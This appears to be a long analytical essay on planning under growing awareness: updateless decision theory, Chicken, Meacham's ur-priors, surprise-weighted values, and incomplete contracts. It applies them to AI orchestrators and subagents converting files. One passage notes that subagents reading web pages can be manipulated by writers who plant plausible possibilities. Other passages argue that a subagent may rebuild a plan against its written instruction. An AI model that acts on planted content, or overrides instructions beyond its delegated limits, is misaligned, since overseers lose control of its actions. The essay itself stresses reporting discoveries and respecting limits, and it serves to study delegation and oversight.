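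To rebuild the plan, he asks what he would have chosen in the bar for an exit with a flood sign. He maximizes 4p − 8p² by setting its slope, 4 − 16p, to zero, which gives p = 1/4 and a value of 1/2. This is the best he can do if he can't tell the exits apart.

Under the rebuilt plan, the driver also gains nothing by deviating at one exit. He is at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5. Leaving is worth 1/5 × 4 = 0.8. Continuing is worth 3 − 1 = 2 at the first exit and −4 at the second, for a weighted average of 0.8. The driver who got 0 went wrong by assuming that he would follow the old plan at the other exit, although the sign gives him the same reason to abandon it at both. Treating the other exit as outside his control, as Aumann and colleagues recommend, did not cause the error.

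He can rebuild the plan without deciding how likely a flood was. Had he given it probability r in the bar, he would have chosen one rule for exits with a sign, p₁, and another for exits without, p₂, to maximize

r(4p₁ − 8p₁²) + (1 − r)(4p₂ − 3p₂²).

The best values are p₁ = 1/4 and p₂ = 2/3 for any r strictly between 0 and 1, because what he does when there is a flood has no effect on trips without one. In problems where actions in the new situation do affect the other cases, the rebuilt plan depends on how probable the new situation is.

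### Open-minded updatelessness

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best to it at the start, even if it later learns something that makes another action look better. Macé and colleagues ask what such an agent should do when its awareness grows, because they worry that advanced AI systems will commit too early. In the game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, so both drivers have a motive to commit before thinking things through. The earlier an agent commits, the more its model is likely to leave out.

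An updateless agent can be closed-minded or open-minded. A closed-minded agent ignores awareness growth and keeps its plan. An open-minded agent works out which probabilities it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of, and switches to the policy that was best by those probabilities. After reading the sign, a closed-minded driver keeps p = 2/3, while an open-minded driver changes to 1/4.

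An open-minded agent can choose only among policies that are consistent with what it has already done. Suppose subagents have converted half of an archive to one format when they discover that another format would have been better for all of it. If they cannot redo the finished half, and a mixed-format archive is useless, their best available policy is to continue with the first format.

Macé and colleagues' version of Chicken, mentioned earlier for its threshold, is a case where the new possibility's probability does matter. An ordinary opponent foresees Alice's policy and keeps going only if she would give way, while a reckless one always keeps going. If p(C) is the prior probability of a reckless opponent, her two policies compare as follows:

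| Alice's policy if the opponent keeps going | Ordinary opponent | Reckless opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0 | −10 | −10p(C) |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is the better policy if −1 > −10p(C), which gives the threshold of 1/10.

Alice's opponent keeps going, and it occurs to her for the first time that the opponent might be reckless. A closed-minded Alice keeps going anyway, while an open-minded Alice first has to choose a value for p(C). Macé and colleagues give the deliberately unrealistic example of someone who always divides probability equally between her hypotheses, and so sets p(C) to 1/2. Her old policy is then worth −5 and swerving is worth −1, so she swerves.

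If Alice simply chose again at that moment, she would swerve whatever the value of p(C), since she would lose 1 by swerving and 10 by crashing. Ordinary opponents would foresee this and always keep going, so she would lose 1 every time, even if only one opponent in a million were reckless. Rebuilding the plan avoids this, but it can require Alice to crash knowingly, which many people will find hard to accept. If p(C) is 1/20, the open-minded policy is to keep going. When Alice sees her opponent do the same, she can infer that he is reckless, because an ordinary opponent would have swerved. She still keeps going and crashes, because that policy was the best one at the start.

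### When a rival arranges the discovery

Suppose p(C) is 1/5, so an open-minded Alice swerves once she is aware of reckless opponents. An ordinary opponent can take advantage of her by continuing straight ahead, because he knows this will make her think of reckless opponents and swerve. Against him she gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if some kind of adversary does best by making it aware of more possibilities, and the agent's new policy then does worse against that adversary than its old one would have.

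Alice could protect herself by being open-minded only when this would not make her exploitable. In this game, that rule returns her to the old policy, which has an expected payoff of −2 when p(C) is 1/5, compared with −1 for swerving. Swerving leaves her 1 worse off against ordinary opponents, whom she meets four times in five, and 9 better off against reckless ones, whom she meets one time in five. On average, she loses 0.8 to the first group and gains 1.8 against the second. The −1 for swerving already includes what ordinary opponents take from her.

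An agent therefore cannot always follow a policy that was best from the start by its present understanding and also be immune to this kind of exploitation. Macé and colleagues prefer the first. They think an agent that endorses its new probabilities and refuses a policy that is worse by those probabilities has to accept that some opponents will exploit it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who first described the race to commit, objects that open-mindedness does not end it. A rival could commit to an outlandish threat that nobody had thought of. Once aware of such rivals, the victim would conclude that the best policy at the start would have been to give in to them, and would give in. Rivals would then compete to surprise each other with commitments rather than to commit first.

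Macé and colleagues reply that the victim is no worse off than if it had always known about such rivals, since it would have chosen to give in in that case too. On their account, other agents gain an incentive only to reveal possibilities that the victim would have wanted to know about in advance.

The reply works only if the victim gives the new possibility the probability she should have given it before the rival did anything. If Alice should have given reckless opponents a probability of 1/20, an open-minded Alice keeps going, and an ordinary opponent gains nothing by surprising her. But if she sets p(C) after seeing him keep going, and treats his move as evidence that reckless opponents are common, he can raise p(C) past the threshold himself. Subagents that read web pages and messages are open to something similar, because the writer of a page or message can mention a possibility the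 orchestrator never considered and make it sound likely.

Sometimes an open-minded agent would do better to make itself closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think it would want this only if at least one of three conditions holds: reconsidering takes more computation, it could lead the agent to beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse, or others respond differently to an agent that cannot reconsider. An orchestrator might forbid its subagents to replan for any of these reasons. A subagent that rebuilds the plan uses time and context it needs for its own part. It may also have drifted from the objective during a long job, and the other subagents can predict a fixed rule more easily than a revised one.

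### Which starting beliefs count

The idea of acting on the plan one would have chosen at the start also applies without awareness growth. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) reaches it through a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on, and each is worth its size to her. If she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. No single piece determines whether she accepts infinitely many, so she always gains by taking the one on offer. She takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Like the driver who leaves at the first exit, she optimizes locally, but in her case the result is worse than declining every piece.

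Some philosophers reply that Eve lacks only the power to bind herself in advance. Meacham answers that a decision rule should also give good results for agents that cannot bind themselves, and proposes one that tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do. Let CS be a comprehensive strategy, which assigns an action to every decision problem the agent could face. Its "cohesive expected utility" is

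CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds w, ic(w : CS) is the agent's initial probability for w on the supposition that it follows the strategy, and iu(w) is the initial value of that world. The agent then does what the best strategy assigns to its present situation. Eve, for example, may stop after a finite number of pieces. The theory does not require her to have made a plan earlier or to have unusual willpower.

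Meacham points out that the strategy takes the agent's current beliefs as an input, in reply to the objection that an agent should act on them and not on its initial beliefs. In the file example, the strategy could be to keep the file if the agent believes a service is reading it, so an agent that follows it responds to what it learns. The agent's initial beliefs determine only which strategy is best.

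Meacham's paper considers three readings of "initial". It does not discuss awareness growth, but the readings lead to different results for a copy that discovers a live service. If ic stands for the first beliefs the agent ever had, the copy should follow a strategy chosen without live services in mind, as a closed-minded agent does. Meacham finds this reading uncomfortable because it seems arbitrary to privilege the first beliefs. He prefers to read ic as "ur-priors", the probabilities the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. These can cover possibilities that nobody had thought of when the work began, so the copy would evaluate strategies much as an open-minded agent does. On the third reading, ic stands for the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. That subject might be aware of possibilities that the copy has still not discovered, so the copy could not work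 out what this version of the theory requires.

Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* lists learning about new theories among the worries that have led people to replace ordinary conditioning with rules based on ur-priors. Meacham also finds that authors use "ur-prior" in several senses, which solve different problems. If an orchestrator told its subagents to "use the prior I should have had", they wouldn't know which sense it meant.

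A second version of Meacham's theory suits an executor that is unsure what the planner would have believed. It uses the agent's current values and averages over the initial beliefs the agent might have had, weighting each set by how likely the agent thinks it is. Suppose a copy is playing Chicken on an orchestrator's behalf and has just become aware of reckless opponents. It thinks the orchestrator would have set p(C) at either 1/20 or 3/10, with equal probability. The average is 0.175, which gives continuing an expected value of −1.75, so the copy should swerve. It would have kept going if it had been sure of the lower figure.

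### Whether rebuilding is faithful to the plan

A subagent that rebuilds the plan may do the opposite of what its instruction says. One can still argue that it is being faithful to the plan, from five premises:

1. The orchestrator chose its plan as a means to an objective and did not value the planned actions for their own sake.
2. Had it been aware of the missing possibility, it would have wanted the plan to take that possibility into account.
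3. The subagent can work out, closely enough, which plan would then have been best.
4. The other executors will follow the same rebuilt plan, or the subagent can allow for what they will do instead.
5. The subagent adds to the model only what it has become aware of, and does not reopen choices that the orchestrator made with the relevant possibilities in view.

If all five are true, the orchestrator's reasons support the rebuilt plan, even where it contradicts the written instruction. A subagent that follows the instruction anyway is relying on a calculation that the orchestrator would have rejected.

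The first premise holds in the file example, where the orchestrator wants the originals deleted only because they take up space. It is less likely to hold when other people rely on the plan. If the orchestrator has told another team that every original will be gone by noon, and that team has arranged to reuse the storage, the comparison of 1 with 0.8 leaves out part of the value of deletion. A subagent that knows about the promise can account for it in the rebuilt plan, but often the subagent won't know. Some instructions are also meant to limit what a subagent may decide, whatever it discovers, and these limits still apply even if the subagent can show that a different action would serve the objective better.

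For the second premise, Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, offer a principle they call Awareness Reflection. Someone deciding whether to become a parent, for example, may expect parenthood to make them aware of kinds of experience they cannot now describe. Steele and Stefánsson argue that this person should value the outcomes as they expect a more aware version of themselves to value them. The principle applies only if the person's awareness grows and nothing else about them changes for the worse, so that they are deferring to someone "exactly like herself except being more aware".

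A copy of the orchestrator does not quite fit this description, because it lacks most of the orchestrator's context. Suppose the orchestrator knows that the company will shut down its old services tonight, before the subagents delete anything, but has never considered that one of those services might read the archive. A subagent that discovers such a service but does not know about the shutdown will keep the original, although the orchestrator would still want it deleted after learning of the service. The loss is only 0.2 here, but the argument for deference fails, because the subagent has noticed a possibility the orchestrator missed but lacks relevant information the orchestrator has. The subagent can fix this by reporting the service to the orchestrator, which will then know about both the service and the shutdown.

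The third premise is more demanding for some problems than for others. The flooded driver can rebuild his plan without knowing the probability of a flood, and a subagent that sees a service reading a file doesn't need to know how common such services are. But Alice has to decide whether p(C) is above 1/10, and two copies in her place could reasonably disagree. Schipper (2025) describes a further difficulty, using a model of an agent that has several priors and uses the one it trusts most. When the agent becomes aware of something new, it may drop that prior and use another, even if it had only a tiny doubt about the first. A copy that changes its prior this way can still call the result a rebuilt plan, but the plan keeps little of the orchestrator's original judgment.

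The fourth premise matters whenever payoffs do not simply add up. Suppose that only one of the two flood signs is standing, and the driver, who sees it, wrongly assumes that there is one at each exit. He continues with probability 1/4 at the exit with the sign and 2/3 at the other. If the sign is at the first exit, the trip is worth

1/4 × (4/3 − 8/3) = −1/3.

If the sign is at the second exit, the trip is worth 2/3 × (3 − 1) = 4/3. Both values are better than the −8/9 he would get by keeping to the old plan, but neither is the best he can do. If he knew that there was only one sign and that he would follow the old plan where he did not see it, he would do best to leave at the sign, which is worth 0 if the sign is at the first exit and 8/3 if it is at the second.

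Local optimization is therefore right when the driver reads the warning at only one exit, although it served him badly when he read it at both. A subagent should rebuild the plan for everyone only if the others are likely to have made the same discovery, or if it can tell them about it. Meacham acknowledges a related weakness in his own theory, which advises an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar to go there and not drink, because that is the best strategy, even though she expects that she would start drinking.

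### Discovery or evidence

The fifth premise requires the subagent to separate what it has become aware of from what it has merely learned. The difference remains even if, as de Canson holds, awareness growth is learning to make finer distinctions. A subagent can understand the distinction between files in use and other files without knowing that a particular file is in use.

A subagent often becomes aware of a possibility and learns that it has occurred at the same time. When it sees a live service reading an old file, it learns both that services can read old files and that one is reading this file. In this example, using both at once does no harm. If the orchestrator had thought of live services, its plan would have had separate branches for files that are visibly in use and files that are not. Keeping a file in one branch doesn't affect the value of deleting a file in the other, so the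 best action in each branch is the best one given everything the subagent can see there. The subagent therefore keeps the file whether it rebuilds the plan from the start or chooses on current evidence.

In Chicken, the awareness that reckless opponents exist and the evidence that Alice is facing one can lead to different actions, because what she does after seeing her opponent keep going affects whether an ordinary opponent keeps going at all. If p(C) was 1/20, the awareness leaves her policy unchanged, but the evidence would make her swerve. An open-minded Alice uses the awareness to choose her policy and lets the evidence determine only which part of it she carries out. If she confuses the two, she loses the benefit of a policy that others can predict.

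A subagent can also mistake bad luck for a contingency that the plan missed. One orchestrator considered earlier expected services to read one old copy in a thousand, and ordered deletion because it was still worth 0.979 per file. Suppose a subagent deletes a file, a service breaks, and the subagent believes that nobody had thought of this. If it rebuilds the plan with the orchestrator's probability, it arrives at the same plan and loses only the time spent rebuilding it. But if the outage alone makes it estimate that more than one per cent of the files are in use, it stops deleting. If the orchestrator's estimate was right, stopping loses 0.179 on every remaining file. An early outage may be good evidence that the estimate was too low, but how good depends on what the estimate was based on, which the subagent may not know.

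A harder problem arises when a subagent finds a missing possibility just by thinking for longer, without observing anything new. Kokotajlo doubts that one can cleanly separate what an agent has observed from what it has worked out, and so doubts that there is a definite prior to reconstruct. Macé and colleagues leave logical uncertainty to later work. If a subagent is allowed to add every conclusion that the orchestrator would have reached with more thought, it can end up with the plan of a much more capable planner. That plan may well be better, but it is hard to say in what sense the subagent is still carrying out the one it received.

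Abram Demski's essay *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) would let agents revise more than their list of possibilities. It starts from a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), so an updateless agent pays on tails.

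In Demski's variant, the predictor returns every week to ask for payment based on the same coin toss, and the updateless agent pays every time. He suspects that by the hundredth week many people would feel foolish for giving up so much for a world that never came about. Open-mindedness, as Macé and colleagues define it, doesn't give the agent a reason to stop paying if it considered both outcomes of the toss from the start, because rebuilding the plan with nothing new to consider produces the same plan.

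Demski thinks the underlying problem is that an updateless agent with a broad prior may fail to learn. Suppose the agent initially assigned a 50% probability to being born in a world ruled by lizards, who richly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse offers like the predictor's. Even after seeing that it is on Earth, the agent will refuse such offers as long as the lizards' rewards would outweigh the gains from accepting. Demski therefore wants agents to learn which prior is correct. If designers had narrowed the right prior down to two candidates and an AI system could find out which was correct, they would want it to use that prior rather than act forever on an equal mixture of the two.

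One reader objects that an ordinary updateless plan can already include an instruction to find out and act accordingly. Demski replies with the example of a machine that does not know whether its designers value puppies or rainbows. A world full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, a world full of rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and the two are equally likely. Finding out and making whichever they value is worth 45 + 50 = 95, while always making rainbows is worth 50. But suppose each set of values also counts what happens in the world where the other set is correct. Always making rainbows is then worth half of 200, or 100, while finding out is still worth 95, so the best plan fixed in advance is to ignore whatever the machine learns about its designers.

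This gives an agent a reason to revise its prior without having become aware of anything new, which weakens the fifth premise. If an executor is allowed to drop a prior it no longer endorses, it can cite almost any disappointing result as grounds for doing so. In an exchange below Demski's essay, Martín Soto doubts that there is any general way to tell safe revisions from unsafe ones. He writes that facts about which beliefs an agent endorses are "just one more part of reality", and that another agent could punish it for responding to them. An agent may stay stuck with its early beliefs unless it updates, but updating leaves it open to exploitation.

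Demski hopes for a compromise in which the agent pays the predictor only some of the time. In his toy example, the predictor will come five times, and the agent has $500 and wants to maximize the product of its final wealth after heads and its final wealth after tails. Paying twice is best, since it leaves $20,500 after heads and $300 after tails. Soto answers that this spreads the choice over several occasions, and that each time the agent still either lets what it has learned affect its action or doesn't.

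Soto thinks no rule can be safe in every environment, so he proposes to study which revisions are safe in particular ones. This is easier to judge for subagents than for agents in general. A subagent that finds a service connected to an old archive can change its plan in response, because nobody decides whether to connect the two by predicting how a subagent would react. But if the subagent is negotiating with another company's agents, they may have chosen what to reveal because they expect it to give in.

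## What a planner can do in advance about what it cannot foresee

An orchestrator can suspect that its model is incomplete without knowing what is missing. For example, earlier jobs may have run into problems that nobody had listed, or it may have looked at only a few folders of a large archive. It can then allow for surprises when choosing a plan, instead of relying on subagents to rebuild the plan after a discovery. This requires comparing actions whose consequences it cannot fully describe.

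### A probability and a value for the unknown

In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) extend their theory of reverse Bayesianism to people who expect to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine. They add one item, x, to the list of known consequences. It means "none of the above" and may stand for one unknown consequence, many, or none.

In their example, a patient chooses between a medicine that doctors have used for some time and a new one that did better in tests. Each might succeed, fail, or have a side effect that nobody has thought of, called x. As in their earlier model, a state gives one result for each medicine, so there are nine states, and five of them involve x. If the old medicine's record convinces the patient that it has no unknown side effects, she gives probability zero to the three states in which it leads to x.

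Karni and Vierø prove that if a decision maker's choices satisfy certain axioms, mostly versions of the standard axioms of expected utility, she chooses as if she had assigned a probability to each state and a utility u to x, the unknown outcome. Suppose she is choosing between two medicines, success is worth 1 to her and failure 0, and the old medicine succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Also suppose she gives the new one a 75 per cent chance of success, a 15 per cent chance of failure and a 10 per cent chance of x. The old medicine is then worth 0.70 and the new one 0.75 + 0.10u, so she takes the new one only if u is above −0.5. If she left x out and kept the odds of success to failure at 5 to 1, the new medicine would be worth about 0.83, and she would take it however much she feared the unknown.

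The theory does not determine what u should be. Karni and Vierø interpret a low value as fear, which makes people prudent, and a high value as excitement. To infer u from choices, they need bets that someone can settle. Nobody can promise the patient x in a state where nothing new turns up, because there would be nothing to deliver. But someone can promise her whatever new consequence turns up, if one does, and her choices among such promises reveal u.

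An orchestrator could have imagined most of what it overlooks, but Karni and Vierø think their theory is still relevant to such cases. Someone who worries that she has overlooked an outcome through inattention is in a similar position to someone who expects something she can't imagine, and the worry affects her choices similarly.

A discovery can also change how much a person thinks is left to discover. Each newly explored region of the Earth left fewer to find, whereas discovering the structure of DNA raised questions nobody had thought to ask. A subagent that finds a live service could likewise conclude that it has found the only gap in the plan, or that the archive has many other unrecorded users. The theory allows both conclusions, so it does not settle how careful the subagent should be with the next file.

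### Which actions invite surprises

In their 2026 paper on causal models, Halpern and colleagues turn the same idea into a formula for the value of an action a. In simplified form, it is

V\*(a) = ξ(a) · v\* + (1 − ξ(a)) · V(a).

Here ξ(a) is the probability that the action leads to an outcome the agent cannot explain with its present models, v\* is the value the agent assigns to such an outcome, and V(a) is the action's expected value if no such outcome occurs. The agent revises ξ as it gains experience.

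In the file example, V is 1 for deleting an original and 0.8 for keeping it. Suppose the orchestrator thinks that deletion has a 5 per cent chance of an unforeseen outcome and keeping has a 1 per cent chance, and sets v\* at −5. Then

- deleting is worth 0.05 × (−5) + 0.95 × 1 = 0.70
- keeping is worth 0.01 × (−5) + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.742

so it keeps the originals, although it cannot name anything that would go wrong. Deletion is the better choice again once v\* is above −3.95. If both actions had the same chance of a surprise, v\* would cancel out and the orchestrator would delete, however bad it expected surprises to be. A general feeling that something may go wrong is therefore no reason to change a plan under this formula. The orchestrator needs some reason to think that one action is more likely than another to bring surprises.

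The value v\* can also be positive. Suppose a subagent could try an unfamiliar conversion tool with an ordinary expected value of 0.2 and an even chance of revealing something unforeseeable, which the subagent values at v\* = 0.9. The formula gives 0.55, so the subagent would prefer this tool to a familiar one worth 0.4, but not to one worth 0.8. Halpern and colleagues note that novelty becomes attractive only when the known possibilities offer a low payoff, but how low depends on v\*. If v\* were 2, the unfamiliar tool would be worth 1.1, and the subagent would prefer it to both familiar tools.

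The formula uses one v\* for all actions. *Lost in objective translation* (Vierø, 2022) argues that people often expect different kinds of surprise from different actions. Someone might expect good surprises from introducing AI into radiology and bad ones from introducing it into warfare. During the COVID-19 pandemic, vaccine sceptics worried about harmful side effects that nobody had ever seen. Unknown side effects can also be welcome, and Viagra's main use began as a side effect. Vierø therefore lets a person distinguish several unknowns, such as "something terrible" and "a minor inconvenience", and value each differently.

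The value an orchestrator assigns to a surprise after each action can change its choice, even when surprises are equally likely. Suppose that without a surprise, deleting a file's original is worth 1 and keeping it is worth 0.8, and that the orchestrator gives both actions a 2 per cent chance of a surprise. It values a surprise after deletion at −20, because the original is gone, and a surprise after keeping at 0.5, because it can still respond. Deletion is then worth 0.58 and keeping 0.794.

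The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin suggest that a planner can get the probabilities and values by induction from experience. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø 2021) reports that, in their work, players in a game can infer from experience that the game has parts they are unaware of, and may find inductive support for believing that particular actions lead to those parts. An orchestrator could set ξ at 5 per cent for deletion if 5 in 100 earlier deletions had consequences that nobody had listed. But an orchestrator that starts every job with an empty context has no such experience unless someone supplies a record of earlier jobs.

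### Why no contingent plan may be good enough

A planner can also decline to fix an action in advance. *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice* (Piermont, 2017) gives the example of Hal, who wants a new phone in six months but has to tell his mother today which one to buy. If Hal knows all the phones and is unsure only about their prices, he can give her a contingent plan that names a phone for every combination of prices. She will then buy what he would have bought, so he has no reason to pay to decide later. But he can't include phones he has never heard of in the plan, even if he suspects there will be some.

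In Piermont's model, a contingent plan is acceptable if the planner is sure that waiting would never lead it to know of a better option than the one the plan prescribes. He proves that a planner that is aware of every option always has an acceptable plan if there are finitely many states. However uncertain it is, it can list everything it might learn and assign the best option to each case. Uncertainty alone therefore cannot explain why a planner would refuse every contingent plan. Piermont proves that such a planner must know that it may be unaware of some option.

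A planner with this suspicion does not always refuse, but Piermont constructs a case in which it does. There are two states. Options worth 0 and 1 exist in both, and an option worth 2 exists only in the second. The planner has never heard of the option worth 2, so no plan it can write gets more than 1 in the second state. Because it cannot rule out that state, it rejects every plan, even if the first state is the actual one and it already knows every option there.

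The orchestrator in the file example has this kind of gap, because it has not thought of pointing the service to the converted file. But Piermont's standard of acceptability is strict, since a plan fails it if even one possible state has a better option. An orchestrator would also consider the value lost by waiting. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a subagent will think of an option worth 0.2 more than the planned one, leaving the choice open is worth 0.01 per file, and the orchestrator should commit to the plan if the subagent's extra deliberation reduces the value by more than that.

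Piermont notes that people may also avoid contingent plans when a court could not verify the events the plans depend on. Orchestrators have another reason to avoid them, since long instructions take up a subagent's context, whereas writing a plan uses no resources in Piermont's model. An instruction that leaves a choice open is therefore not proof that the orchestrator suspected a gap in its model.

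Economists had already studied a weaker form of the same behaviour. In 1979 David Kreps described people who choose a menu today and an option from it later, and who never prefer a menu to a larger one that contains it. One interpretation is that they want to be able to respond to unforeseen contingencies, but Piermont shows that ordinary uncertainty can always explain such preferences. Suppose that option A is worth 0 in the first state and 2 in the second, C is worth 2 and 0, and B is worth 1 in both. Someone who will learn the state before choosing an option prefers a menu of A and C to a menu of B alone, but she would do equally well with a plan that prescribes C in the first state and A in the second. This is consistent with Li's argument that unawareness makes people want flexibility, because that argument does not imply that everyone who wants flexibility is unaware of something.

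Later steps in a long job are more exposed to discoveries than earlier ones. In Vierø's 2021 multi-period model, a planner who knows that its awareness may grow cannot design a contingent plan that is sure to remain optimal at later steps. It plans with its best estimates of what it will want, and its plans are consistent looking forward. After a discovery, it may change course and still consider the original plan right given its awareness at the time. An orchestrator with a ten-stage plan could likewise treat the first stage as settled and the later ones as estimates.

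### Looking for what is missing

A planner can search for surprises instead of waiting for them. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study when such a search succeeds. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of repeated choice. In each state the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state with probabilities that depend on the action. In their version, the agent is unaware of some of its possible actions but has a special "explore" action, which may reveal a new one. Exploring might mean thinking about a chess position or pressing buttons in an unfamiliar video game.

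The search depends on the discovery probability D(j, t), the chance of finding a new action on attempt t if j actions are still missing and all earlier attempts have failed. This probability rises with each attempt when someone is looking for the power button on a new phone, because fewer places are left to check. It may fall when someone is looking for a mathematical proof, and it stays the same for random trials in a fixed set of possibilities.

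An agent can learn to act nearly optimally if the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … grows without limit. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. The reason is easiest to see when one action is missing. The chance that it is still missing after t attempts is the product of the chances of failure on each attempt. With D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)², the product is

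(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) ⋯ (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)),

which is always more than one half. The agent has less than an even chance of ever finding the action, even if it knows that exactly one is missing and how much it is worth. The table compares this case with two others.

| Chance of discovery on attempt t | Still missing after 10 attempts | Still missing after 100 attempts | In the long run |
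|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1)² | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 1/(t + 1) | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| always 1/10 | 35% | less than 0.01% | 0% |

When the sum grows without limit, how fast it grows determines how long learning takes. Halpern and colleagues' algorithm keeps exploring in each state until the discovery probabilities add up to ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With ten states, a 5 per cent chance of failure and a constant discovery probability of 1/10, the algorithm makes 67 attempts in each state.

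These results assume that new actions do not become harder to find when more of them are missing. Halpern and colleagues give an example without this assumption, in which the chance that t attempts find nothing when j actions are missing is j/(t + j). If the agent knows that at most ten actions are missing, 190 failed attempts are good evidence that none are, because the chance of that many failures would otherwise be at most 5 per cent. Without such a limit, no number of failed attempts is reassuring, because there could be nine times as many missing actions as attempts, and the search would then find nothing 90 per cent of the time.

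Before it settles on a plan, an orchestrator can explore by asking what it might have missed or by having a subagent inspect part of the archive. If it keeps asking the same model, the discovery probability probably falls quickly, because copies tend to overlook the same things. The probability stays closer to constant if the subagent inspects files at random. If one file in a hundred visibly belongs to a live service, and the subagent would notice this, a random sample of 299 files has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such file.

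The theory is less suitable as a guide to what subagents should try. Halpern and colleagues assume that exploring doesn't change the state, and they judge a policy by its average reward over a long run, in which early losses hardly count. Their algorithm is also deliberately optimistic, assigning the highest possible reward to any action it has not tried often enough. A subagent that treated deletion this way would delete things to learn the effects, and would break live services in the process.

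### What to write in the instruction

Suppose the orchestrator has not thought of live services but expects to have missed something. It could write:

"We need the disk space, and everything that works today should still work afterwards. Convert each file and move the original to the holding folder, which I will empty in a week. If you learn something about a file that could affect either aim and isn't mentioned here, leave the original where it is, tell me what you found and carry on with the next file."

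An orchestrator that leaves a subagent free to choose also has to tell it the purpose of the task. In Piermont's model, the person who waits will later rank any new options by his own preferences, but a subagent that has only an instruction may have nothing to rank them by. The purpose should be broad enough to cover things the orchestrator did not foresee. A subagent told "we need the disk space" would have a reason to delete a file that a service reads, while "everything that works today should still work" protects the service without naming it. Piermont proves that a list of contingent rules can fall short however long it is, but his theorem does not show that a subagent will interpret a statement of purpose as the orchestrator meant it.

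The holding folder makes the main step reversible for a week. Suppose it lowers the value of an untroubled deletion from 1 to 0.98. If an unforeseen problem arises, immediate deletion is worth −20, as before, but with the folder someone can restore the file, and the outcome is worth −0.2. With ξ as the probability of such a problem, the options compare as follows:

- immediate deletion: 1 − 21ξ
- holding folder: 0.98 − 1.18ξ
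- keeping every original: 0.8, if keeping brings no surprises

The folder is the best of the three options when ξ is between about 0.1 and 15 per cent, so an orchestrator that can only guess at ξ can still be fairly confident in choosing it. The comparison supports reversible steps only when they are easy to undo, someone notices the problem in time, and restoring the file repairs the damage. The folder makes things worse if the overlooked fact is a privacy law that requires immediate deletion.

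The last sentence of the instruction sets a default for surprises. Unlike a plain "if anything else comes up", it applies to any relevant fact that the instruction does not mention, even if the main rule already covers the file. Vierø's work on different kinds of unknown supports this wording. Observers can verify that something new has happened, but not whether a person regards it as terrible or trivial, so bets and contracts cannot depend on that judgment. Similarly, an orchestrator can check afterwards whether its instruction mentioned a fact more easily than it can check whether a subagent was right to regard a discovery as a "serious problem". The subagent must still judge whether the fact could affect either aim.

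None of these theories proves that the default should be cautious. Karni and Vierø's axioms allow a planner to welcome the unknown, and in Halpern and colleagues' formula a high v\* favours the action with more surprises. Grant and Quiggin's inductive reasoning can justify caution where experience suggests that an action leads to bad surprises, but only as a rule of thumb. As Piermont points out, a player in Grant and Quiggin's model of games cannot know, within the formal logic, that it is unaware of something, so Grant and Quiggin loosen the connection with the logic and consider heuristics instead. Caution has some independent support for changes to a working system, because other people may rely on the system's present state in ways the orchestrator doesn't know about.

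Finishing or undoing a step is sometimes safer than stopping partway through. If a subagent has moved half of a folder when it finds something unexpected, a service that needs all the files together may fail until someone moves the rest or puts the first half back. Stopping can also delay the work unnecessarily if the discovery turns out to be harmless. When some steps are known to be dangerous to interrupt, the orchestrator should give them their own default, such as restoring the whole folder before reporting.

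## Incomplete contracts and who decides when instructions are silent

An orchestrator can tell a subagent to leave a puzzling file where it is and report what it found, but someone still has to decide what happens to the file. Employers, firms and courts face the same problem when an agreement does not cover a situation that comes up. Economists call such an agreement an incomplete contract, and call the right to decide what it leaves open a residual control right. Most of their theory concerns people with conflicting interests, so only part of it applies to copies of a model that share an objective.

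### Why contracts have gaps

A complete contract would specify what each party must do, and what each receives, in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, list many reasons why people do not write such contracts. The parties may not think of a situation, or may find that drafting a clause for it costs more than the clause is worth. They may also leave it out because nobody could prove that it had occurred. Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, stress that the parties may be unable to describe a situation precisely enough for a court to verify later that it occurred.

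Instructions to subagents have gaps for the same reasons. An orchestrator might overlook live services, or leave out a rule about them to save space. It might also write "keep any file that a customer still needs", which a subagent cannot follow if it has no way to find out what customers need.

A contract can also look complete and still fail to capture what the parties meant. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties would not have wanted delivery to be required if a hurricane destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas were rotten. The instruction to convert each file and delete the original is incomplete in the same way, because its wording covers even the file that a live service reads.

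Some gaps in contracts are deliberate. The parties may expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, or they may prefer to let a better-informed court fill the gap. One party may know of a missing contingency and keep quiet because raising it would reveal something unfavourable. For example, a seller who proposes a clause about lawsuits gives the buyer reason to suspect that a lawsuit is coming.

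### Authority in place of description

In 1951 the economist Herbert Simon compared two ways of buying someone's work. In a sales contract the parties fix the task in advance, while in an employment contract the worker accepts a wage and lets the employer choose the task later, within limits Simon called the worker's area of acceptance.

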